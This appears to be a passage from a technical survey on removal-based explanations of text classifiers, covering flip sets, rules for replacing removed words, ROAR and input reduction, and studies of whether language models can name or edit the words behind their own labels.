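|---|---|---|
| Cutting | "a good stone for director Sprecher" | What label does this shorter text get? |
| Mask token | the sentence with a special token in place of "stepping" | What label does the text get with a marked gap? |
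| Zero vector | the sentence with zeros as the embedding of "stepping" | What label does the text get with an embedding that belongs to no word? |
| Blocked attention | the whole sentence, but no other position can use "stepping" | What label does the text get if the network cannot read this word? |
| Averaging | versions with "stepping", "rolling", "casting" and so on | What label does the text get on average if this word is unknown? |

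Cutting a word can change the meaning of the words that remain. Here "good" describes a stone after the cut, and every later word moves up one place. The other rules keep the remaining words in their original positions.

Blocked attention works only in transformers, where each position updates its numbers with a weighted average of the numbers at other positions. It sets the removed word's weight to zero and rescales the other weights so they add up to 1.

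Averaging needs a second model to guess the missing word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposed using BERT for this, arguing that replacing words with zeros exaggerates the importance of words that matter little. If f is the classifier's score for a label, the new score is

average score = Σ p(w | other words) × f(text with w)

where the sum runs over the candidate words w, and p is the probability BERT gives to each. For this gap, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, "rolling" 0.005 and "casting" 0.002.

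Researchers still disagree on how to remove a word. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) inserts the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, while *DMDIntel* (2026) inserts blank spaces. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead of cutting tokens, because cutting them would shift the positions of other tokens and require splitting the text into tokens again.

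### The objection from strange inputs

Any of these rules can give the classifier an input unlike those it trained on, known as an out-of-distribution input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used this to object to a common test of explanations, which removes the supposedly important features and measures how far accuracy falls. Their argument has four steps:

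1. Machine learning assumes that a model will meet inputs similar to its training data.
2. Inputs with some features replaced break this assumption.
3. Accuracy on them can therefore fall even if the replaced features held no useful information.
4. So a fall in accuracy does not establish that those features were informative.

They worked with images, where the effect can be very large. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was 76.68 per cent accurate. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

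Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It takes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, removes them from both the training and test data, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. Three popular gradient-based methods seemed to work when tested without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than a random ranking.

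An artificial dataset with 4 informative features out of 16 shows how this can happen. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model that the explanation was about. If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias in ROAR's scores related to how blurry an importance map is. ROAR can compare methods across a dataset, but it cannot check a flip set, which concerns one text and one trained classifier.

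### What training leaves undecided

Hase and colleagues don't accept Hooker and colleagues' argument when the question is about a single trained model, because then replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar means asking about a different model. This seems right to me for flip sets, because their definition refers only to one fixed classifier's labels. If removing two words changes the label, they form a flip set, however odd the remaining text is.

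Hase and colleagues have a different objection, which is about how people understand explanations:

1. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data about the evidence in a text.
2. The training data do little to determine the model's output on inputs unlike them.
3. That output therefore depends more on other things, such as the random starting values of the model's weights and its prior, meaning the tendencies its designers built in before training.
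4. An explanation based on such inputs partly reflects these things, which readers do not expect.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word with the mask token produces an input that never appeared in the model's sentiment training. The token did appear in BERT's pretraining, but without a sentiment label. Even so, each word's importance is calculated as the model's score for that word minus its score for the mask token.

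Two training runs could produce classifiers that give the same probability for every word in the dictionary but different probabilities for the mask token. Suppose both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask token 0.90, the importance of "good" is 0.05 and removing it does not change the label. If the other gives the token 0.20, the importance is 0.75 and {good} is a flip set.

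The first step of the argument is the weakest, because Hase and colleagues suggest what people expect but do not test it. An engineer who wants to know whether an installed spam filter depends on one word needs to know how that copy behaves, including any chance effects of its training. Random starting values also affect outputs on ordinary texts, so masked texts differ only in degree. The objection matters most when someone uses a flip set to show what a classifier has learned about a word.

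The choice of replacement also matters more when more words are missing. Deleting a single token barely lowers accuracy, but in *Double Trouble*, deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 points on film reviews, 26 on sentence pairs and 18 on reading comprehension. Some of that drop must come from lost evidence, but texts with so many gaps are also much less like ordinary text.

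### Which rule disturbs a classifier least

Hase and colleagues compared the five rules on two datasets, the SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2, a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on each dataset, using different random seeds. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from the test texts, choosing the same tokens for every rule, and measured accuracy. They took a smaller drop in accuracy to mean that the altered texts were less unusual for the classifier.

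Blocked attention and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best rule:

| Classifier and dataset | Largest lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

The weakest rules were further behind. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points less accurate than the mask token. Both keep the other words in their places, so the difference must come from what replaces the removed word.

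Averaging was often more than 10 points behind the best rule, although it was the only one that gave the classifier complete sentences. This may be because the new words themselves influence the classifier. With 80 per cent of a review missing, a language model might fill a gap with "dull" as easily as with "lovely". Hase and colleagues used only ten sampled versions of each text, but samples of up to 100 did no better in their preliminary tests.

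Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, since a classifier should make more mistakes when the evidence is gone. Using the same tokens for every rule mostly solves this, except for averaging, which adds words. The experiment also doesn't directly test the argument about random seeds, which would require checking whether the ten copies agree on which words matter.

Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or the mask token for classifiers trained in the usual way. The choice matters much less if the classifier has also trained on texts with missing words.

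### When the likeliest word is the original one

Averaging has another weakness, which affects even single words. Suppose a classifier gives the "stepping stone" review a 0.90 probability of being positive, but only 0.10 with any other word in place of "stepping". The label depends entirely on that word. The average score is nevertheless

0.979 × 0.90 + 0.021 × 0.10 = 0.883

so "stepping" seems to have almost no importance. BERT has put the word back in nearly every version.

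For any classifier, if BERT gives the original word probability *p*, the average score cannot fall below *p* times the original score. In a two-label task, the label cannot change as long as that product is above 0.5.

*Double Trouble* found that BERT's first guess for a removed word was the original word 49 per cent of the time on film reviews, 60 per cent on sentence pairs and 65 per cent on reading comprehension. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of at least 0.81. If the classifier's output is averaged over BERT's guesses, weighted by their probabilities, removing a word that BERT gives a probability of 0.81 cannot change the label of a two-label classifier that is more than 62 per cent confident.

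In one sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT could predict each of the three words almost perfectly from the others. All three had importance scores near zero, even with random numbers in the classifier's last layer. Averaging over likely replacements measures how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. This is useful to know, but it doesn't always show whether the classifier uses the word.

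*Double Trouble* also compared averaging with plain cutting as ways of ranking words. One test removed the top-ranked words one at a time, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. Lower is better:

| Dataset and test | Averaging | Cutting |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test cuts words out | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test replaces words using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
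| e-SNLI, test cuts words out | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test replaces words using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations to SNLI. Each method did better when the test used that method's own rule for replacing removed words. The original evidence for averaging came from a test that replaced words using BERT, and that test did not compare averaging with simply deleting words.

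ROAR, which retrains the classifier after removing the words ranked most important, gives a fairer comparison. Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better ranking. With the top 10 per cent of words removed from SST-2, accuracy was 74.6 per cent using the ranking from cutting and 76.2 per cent using the ranking from averaging. Removing random words left it at 89.2 per cent. The small advantage for cutting was statistically significant, but the two rankings did not differ significantly with 20 or 30 per cent of words removed, or when BERT filled the gaps in the retraining data. Averaging was therefore no better than cutting, although it takes far more computation.

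Filling gaps did help when many words were missing. *Double Trouble* changed LIME to fill each gap with BERT's most likely word, and the new rankings did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME's under three versions of ROAR.

### Flip sets under different rules

The three-word review shows how the rule can change a flip set. The toy classifier gives 3 points for "great" and 1 each for "good" and "fun", then subtracts 1.5. Suppose each removed word leaves a mask token, which has a weight of its own:

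| Weight of the mask token | Minimum flip sets | Size |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | {great} | 1 |
| 0 (same as cutting) | {great, good} and {great, fun} | 2 |
| 0.4 | {great, good, fun} | 3 |

If the mask token has a weight of 0.4, replacing "great" and "good" with it leaves a score of 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the review stays positive. If the training texts contained no mask tokens, they provide no basis for choosing among these weights. A report of a flip set should therefore name the replacement rule, because removing the same words may change the label under one rule but not under another.

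Finding a five-word set whose removal changes the label can take hundreds of runs of the classifier, but testing that set under a second removal rule, such as blocked attention, takes only one more. If the label changes under both rules, the result is less likely to depend on what replaced the words. If it changes only under the first, the set is still a flip set under that rule, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on those words.

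### Language models without a mask token

The recommendation to use a mask token came from tests on BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in masked words. Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it, and their training may not include a mask token.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how strange the altered texts are for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model. One version had extra training on the classification task, known as fine-tuning. The other was a general model trained to follow instructions. They replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the tokens in film reviews, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than about 99 per cent of the original reviews. They also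 tried a separate language model, called an editor, which filled the gaps with words meant to change the label. The ranges cover six ways of choosing which tokens to replace:

| Rule | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
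| Editor | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

For the instruction-following model, almost every text with mask tokens was out-of-distribution. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's general knowledge of language, so the fine-tuned model may have become worse at telling odd texts from normal ones.

They also ranked the six methods by how many tokens each had to replace before the label changed, which is close to comparing flip set sizes. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar under all the rules. For the instruction-following model, they were similar only between different editors. Editors keep the text natural but add evidence for another label, so the new words may cause the change, rather than the loss of the old ones.

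Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, ran a related test on seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and cut or replaced the rest. They counted how often the kept tokens preserved the original score better than random selections of the same size; chance would give 50 per cent. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the rate was 59.8 per cent when they cut the other tokens, but 12.9 per cent when they replaced them with the token for unknown words and 13.4 per cent when they used padding. They attribute the low rates to degenerate output from the model, and did not use either replacement in their main tests.

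They compared cutting with filling the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that point to a label. The two rules can give very different results:

| Model and dataset | Cutting | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In 5 of the study's 28 comparisons, changing the rule for replacing removed words moved a result across the 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence. The study recommends reporting results under at least two rules. Its test removed four fifths of the text, so the rules probably disagree less often for flip sets of two or three words.

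For autoregressive models, then, cutting words is a better default than replacing them with a mask token, at least when few words are missing. Repeating the test with a second rule, such as blocked attention, can check the result. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), however, inserts mask tokens into language models and claims that this avoids out-of-distribution effects. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemma and GPT-2.

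Diffusion language models are an exception, because they learn by filling in masked tokens throughout a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token in these models comes to represent missing information. But the token may still not be neutral. When *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added mask tokens to the input of the diffusion model LLaDA, performance fell by up to 23 points for the basic version and 27 for the instruction-following one. Adding dots instead lowered performance by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In another diffusion model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

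Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's output rather than change the replacement rule. They are concerned that masking can push a model towards one label regardless of the text. To measure this, they compare how often the model chooses each label on complete and on masked inputs. If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews positive but 80 per cent of masked ones, the masking is probably biasing it towards "positive".

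The MCal method multiplies the model's raw scores by a small table of learned numbers and adds a constant to each. It learns these numbers from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected label for the masked input matches the original label for the complete one. On images, tables of patient data, and medical questions answered by Llama 3.1, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did.

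This correction could hide some real flips, because MCal is trained to restore the original label even when the missing words were the reason for it. MCal has few parameters and receives no information about which words are missing, which limits this effect. Still, a flip set found after the correction applies to the corrected classifier and may not change the original classifier's label.

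## Whether the removed words explain the decision

A flip set that changes the label under two replacement rules is a solid finding about a classifier, but it is still only a list of words. Most people who ask for such a list want to know why the classifier chose the label. Getting from the list to a reason takes four claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Removing the words changes the label.
2. The label changes because the classifier has lost the information in those words.
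3. The classifier relied on those words when it read the full text.
4. Someone who reads the list comes away with a correct view of the classifier.

### From a flip to a reason

Running the classifier on the text without the removed words shows whether the label changes. Martens and Provost call their explanations "always correct in the technical sense", because the search returns only sets of words that it has tested.

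It is easier to show that removing words changes the output than to establish why. Deletion leaves an unusual text, and Hase and colleagues object that training does little to determine a model's output on such texts. One control is to delete the same number of other words at random. If deleting "great" and "good" changes the label but deleting almost any other pair does not, the gaps alone probably didn't cause the change. But this control cannot show whether the label changed because a word was lost or because the meaning of its neighbours changed, as happens when "not" is deleted from "not bad".

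It is even more doubtful that the classifier relied on exactly those words, because a text often has several minimum flip sets and a program may report only one. The flip set supports the claim that the label depended on keeping at least one of its words, given the rest of the text, but not that the classifier ignored everything else.

An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on, or "the true reasoning process of the model" in a widely used definition by Jacovi and Goldberg. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) quote this definition in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

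How plausible an explanation looks doesn't show whether it is faithful. On one web page that Martens and Provost's classifier marked as adult content, the flip set included "welcome". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, but a reader who doesn't think of this may find the word out of place. Conversely, a list of opinion words from a film review will convince most people, even if they don't know whether the classifier used those words.

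### Reducing a question to "did"

A small set of words that is enough to produce a decision may not be the reason for it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with input reduction, which removes the least important word from a text, runs the model again, and repeats for as long as the output stays the same. The words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

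Measuring leave-one-out importance directly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. They report that the estimate selects the same words for removal. To find shorter texts, they also used beam search, which follows several promising sequences of deletions at once and can remove any of the five least important words at each step.

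The experiments covered three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. Words were removed only from the question or the second sentence. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA, and the models stayed about as confident as before.

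One SQuAD paragraph says that Nikola Tesla spent money John Jacob Astor had invested in a lighting system on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

In another example, the paragraph names the places where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" was the least important word, so it was removed first. Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model kept giving the Broncos' practice ground. Its confidence stayed near 0.9 through five deletions, which left "Where did practice Super?", and fell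 sharply only when "Where" was also removed.

Feng and colleagues then gave people the shortened texts, using 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. Workers also saw each original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

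| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers; the other accuracies are percentages. On most tasks people could no longer answer, and their preferences were close to chance. The SNLI results are more mixed. Accuracy hardly fell for pairs labelled "neither" and stayed well above chance for contradictions, but it dropped below the 33 per cent expected from guessing for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. People may be reluctant to say that a fragment follows from anything.

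### Overconfidence or bad data

Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct label on ordinary texts, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about a text that fits no label. They considered whether the models had trained for too long, but copies saved earlier in training behaved much the same. Fine-tuning the models to be uncertain about reduced texts made the reduced texts longer, which fits this explanation.

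The leftover words may instead be a real reason for the decision, though a bad one, and the results of Feng and colleagues partly support this. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a network with a different design, it assigned the same label 81.3 per cent of the time, which would be unlikely if the label depended on a quirk of one network. They also note that the second sentences in SNLI contain accidental cues to the label, strong enough to train a model without the first sentence. A leftover word may be one of these cues.

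Image classifiers show the same problem, though the data seem to contribute more to it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the backward selection method for sufficient subsets to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept 5 per cent of each image's pixels and blanked out the rest. The networks classified these reduced images as accurately as the full ones, and slightly more confidently. New networks trained only on the reduced images also did well on test images reduced in the same way, so the remaining pixels carry statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

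One weakness of their result is that the original network chose which pixels to keep, so the positions of the dots could reveal its decision to the new network even if their colours were uninformative. The dots also transferred poorly between networks. One network classified its own selections with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but three others, including a second copy of the same design, reached only 26 to 29 per cent on them. Feng and colleagues found the opposite with SNLI. A sufficient subset may reflect a cue that many models learn or one that a single model happened to pick up, and testing the subset on a second model helps to tell which.

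The "Broncos" result is still faithful, because the model did keep its answer without the word. Leave-one-out importance would correctly give "Broncos" a low score. As Feng and colleagues point out, the fault lies in the model. A person therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it makes sense.

### What carries over to flip sets

Input reduction removes words without changing the output, whereas removing a flip set changes it. "Did" is a sufficient subset of the question because removing all the other words together doesn't change the output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that flip sets are nonsense, but three of its lessons apply to them.

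Overconfidence makes flip sets longer. If a model keeps its answer after "Broncos" is removed, that word alone is not a flip set, although a person would say the question depends on it. The search then has to delete more words until the output changes, and the last word deleted may matter only because the others are already gone. A long flip set, or none at all, can mean either that the text held plenty of evidence or that the model stays confident after the evidence is gone.

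A word's importance can also change during the search. Feng and colleagues tracked the leave-one-out scores as they shortened the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At the second step, "advertisement" was the most important word. At the third it was the least important, although the search had removed only one other word and the answer was the same. A deletion that barely affects the output can still change the relative importance of the remaining words, which they call second-order sensitivity.

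A greedy search such as SEDC picks each new word by its effect on an already shortened text. With a neural network, the later words in a long flip set may therefore reflect how the network handles fragments more than how it processed the original. Linear classifiers don't have this problem, because a word's contribution is the same whichever other words are missing, so Martens and Provost's main results are unaffected.

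The amount of remaining text also matters. Input reduction typically left one or two words. Removing a two-word flip set from a 120-word review leaves 118 words, most of them in unbroken phrases, and the classifier behaves much more as it normally does. Short flip sets are therefore better evidence than long ones, and they are also easier to read.

Feng and colleagues' human test could be adapted slightly for flip sets by showing people the text without the removed words and asking them for a label. If people change their answer too, they and the classifier probably depend on the same evidence. If they keep the original label, the classifier needed words that people didn't, and it may be worth finding out why.

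### Explaining mistakes

Odd explanations are often more useful to a developer than sensible ones. Martens and Provost's best evidence for this comes from pages where the classifier disagreed with the human label. On those pages, the words whose removal changed the output revealed some incorrect labels, and also showed that the classifier had wrongly learned to treat words such as "airline" as signs of adult content.

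Explanations of adult pages that the classifier missed pointed to gaps in the training data. Martens and Provost suggest that "bikini" counted against the adult label because the training set may have had too few adult pages that mix nude pictures with pictures of celebrities in bikinis. The most frequent words in the explanations of missed pages were "found", "blog" and "policy". Other words were plainly sexual and should have counted toward the adult label. These did not stand out in a list of the classifier's most negative weights, so a developer would have missed them without looking at individual pages.

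Sometimes the search returns nothing, or a list that makes no sense to the reader. Martens and Provost call the account of why this happened a hyper-explanation. They distinguish several cases, and each suggests something different to do:

| What the user sees | Possible reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No flip set, default class | The page has no words that the classifier associates with another class | Extend the vocabulary or add training pages |
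| A flip set for a default decision | Other words outweighed the evidence for another class | Check whether those words deserve their weight |
| No flip set within the size limit, other class | Too many words support the class | Show the best partial set |
| An odd flip set, label disputed | The classifier or the human label is wrong | Correct the label or the training data |
| An odd flip set, label correct | The classifier learned an unexpected pattern | Show the most similar training page of the same class |

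The last remedy supplements the flip set with a similar training page. The removed words show what the decision depended on, and the training page suggests where that dependence came from. For example, the training page most similar to the wrongly marked investment page seemed to be a collection of links on many topics. Either somebody had carelessly labelled it as adult, or its adult material was in pictures, which the classifier could not process.

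Whether the removed words explain the decision also depends on who is reading. Martens and Provost distinguish developers, who want to repair the model, from managers, who have to approve it, and customers, who want a particular decision justified. They also separate learning how the model works from learning how the world works. Knowing that removing "searches" and "airline" changes the decision helps a developer. A customer could wrongly conclude from it that airline pages tend to be adult, even though the explanation is faithful to the model.

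Martens and Provost acknowledge that they did not rigorously study how much insight the explanations provide, and propose testing whether the explanations change decision makers' judgement. Their examples show that an expert can find faults this way, but not how often, or whether the expert would have found them as quickly by reading the pages.

### Scores that reward deletion

Because researchers can't observe a model's true reasons, they usually grade an explanation by deleting the words it picks out and measuring how much the output changes, with scores such as comprehensiveness. This test favors methods that choose words by deleting them.

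*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that no ranking can beat leave-one-out importance on two common scores. One score checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label. The other compares the ranking of the words with how much confidence falls when each word is removed alone. Leave-one-out importance is defined by those falls, so it agrees with them perfectly. Another score counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the label changes. Any ranking that begins with a minimum flip set gets the best possible result on this score by definition.

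No existing method automatically scores best on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but one can search for the word ranking that does. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences. Their rankings scored 0.740 for comprehensiveness, against 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.509 for leave-one-out. For sufficiency, where lower is better, they scored 0.020 against LIME's 0.033. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts these scores would use a method that doesn't optimise them.

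The usual objection to optimizing a score directly is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in word rankings found by searching for a high deletion score. The rankings also did well on average on other deletion scores, were competitive in tests where the right answer was known, and gave no strong evidence of exploiting flaws in the model. These results are reassuring about the search, but Zhou and Shah also observe that anyone can invent a score that favors a given method by measuring how close an explanation comes to that method's own output. They conclude that explanations should be judged by how useful they are in practical tasks.

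Hsia and colleagues challenged the scores by changing the model. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the selected words, or has had them removed. They then added a wrapper that sends complete texts to the original classifier. For the other texts, the wrapper gives the original label a confidence of 1 if only the selected words remain and 0 if they have been removed.

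Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 without the selected words. Comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second figure to zero, which raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible for that review. In the experiments, the selected words were the top 10 per cent of each text. These are the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews:

| How the words were chosen | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
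|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapped classifier was exactly as accurate as the original on complete reviews, and the explanations for those reviews were essentially unchanged. But randomly chosen words scored far higher on the wrapped classifier than LIME's words had on the original.

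The trick applies directly to flip sets. Whenever the detector finds that the selected words are missing, the wrapper switches to another label, so even a random tenth of the review becomes a flip set. Removing those words does change the label, but that doesn't show how the classifier treats complete reviews, because two classifiers can agree on every complete text and have entirely different flip sets.

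Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, and one could reasonably call it a new model with its own true explanations. The danger is greatest when a benchmark compares models, or lets people train a model and an explanation method together for a high score. Comparing two explanation methods on the same unmodified classifier is safer, as long as neither wins merely because it optimises the score.

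### Asking language models about their own labels

A language model can both classify a text and answer questions about the classification, so we could ask it which words were decisive. This would take much less computation than searching for them by masking. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the model's answers are right.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o to label reviews and name the most important words. They masked those words, then had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment and classify the result. On short product reviews, replacing one word changed the label in 82 per cent of cases for Llama and 69 per cent for GPT-4o. On film reviews averaging 213 words, replacing three words changed it in 65 per cent of cases for Llama and 44 per cent for GPT-4o.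 First showing the model an edited review with the opposite label usually helped a little, but each dataset had only 100 reviews, so a five-point gap represents five reviews.

These rates probably overstate how well the models identify the words behind their decisions. The replacement words add evidence for the other label, and a well-placed "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning whichever word it replaces. Tan and colleagues did not compare replacing the named words with replacing random ones, so it is unclear how much the choice of words mattered. They also attribute Llama's higher rates to its output being easier to change, which is unrelated to how well it identifies the reasons for its decisions.

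In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama 3 8B listed the important words in news articles, 64.5 per cent of the lists included at least one word that was not in the article. Yet 93.5 per cent of the edits it made with the help of those lists changed the label it gave the article. A model can evidently change its own label for a text by rewriting it, even when it cannot identify the words that produced the original label.

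The other approach is to ask the model for the edited text. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters texts from six datasets. Each model answered, revised the text to change its answer to a given target, and then answered the revised text in a new conversation. On film-review sentences, six of the seven reached the target in 84 to 99 per cent of cases. But the successful revisions were hardly minimal, with average edit distances between 42 and 80 per cent of the text's length.

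On school mathematics problems, success ranged from 0 to 13 per cent. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of sweets, the weight triples, 2 pounds are added and the total doubles, giving 16. Asked to make the answer 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. When it solved the revised problem, it answered 26.

Checking the revision in the same conversation can make a false explanation look correct. One Mistral model's success on these problems rose from 0 to 86 per cent when the earlier conversation stayed in its context, presumably because it could copy the target answer from there.

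None of these tests measures how close an edit comes to the smallest possible one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using tasks with only two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. Each dataset contained every combination of feature values, fewer than 2,000 in all. They collected a model's prediction for each combination, so they could find the nearest case with a different prediction.

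They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to change a case so that the prediction would reverse. Without further instructions, the models nearly always succeeded, but by changing far more than necessary. When a house had to cost over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms, 46 per cent of the time. When told to make the smallest change, the models changed too little, and their average success rate on the income data fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all datasets, the seven models together found the smallest change that would reverse the prediction in 2.9 per cent of cases without this instruction and 14.9 per cent with it.

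Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of the failed changes. For one model, they reworded the prediction task 50 times, and 91.4 per cent of the failed changes failed under every wording, so an unstable classifier did not explain them. The reasoning models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model discussed the decision as if another system had made it. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

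More recent results on text look better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from two families to reverse their own label with minimal edits. These are some of the success rates with the basic prompt:

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
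| Llama 3.1, 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. For Qwen on film reviews, that share rose from 30 per cent in the smallest model to 59 per cent in the largest, averaged over three prompts.

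Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they set a harder task than Kalyvas and colleagues did. Swapping a few opinion words in a film review for their opposites will usually reverse the label, and doing so doesn't require knowing exactly where the model's threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, but did not claim that the edits were the smallest possible. The largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews changed 22 per cent of the text on average, about the same as MiCE's and probably far more than a minimum flip set would need.

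One of Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts had the model list the decisive words first and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the human evidence. Their figures only partly support their claim that it also made the explanations less faithful. Averaged over the ten models, the success rate was slightly higher than with the basic prompt, at 59 against 58 per cent on film reviews and 67 against 66 per cent on sentence pairs. But the two largest Qwen models' explanations became less faithful as they became more plausible. Both models' success rates fell, from 94 to 83 per cent on film reviews for the 72-billion-parameter version.

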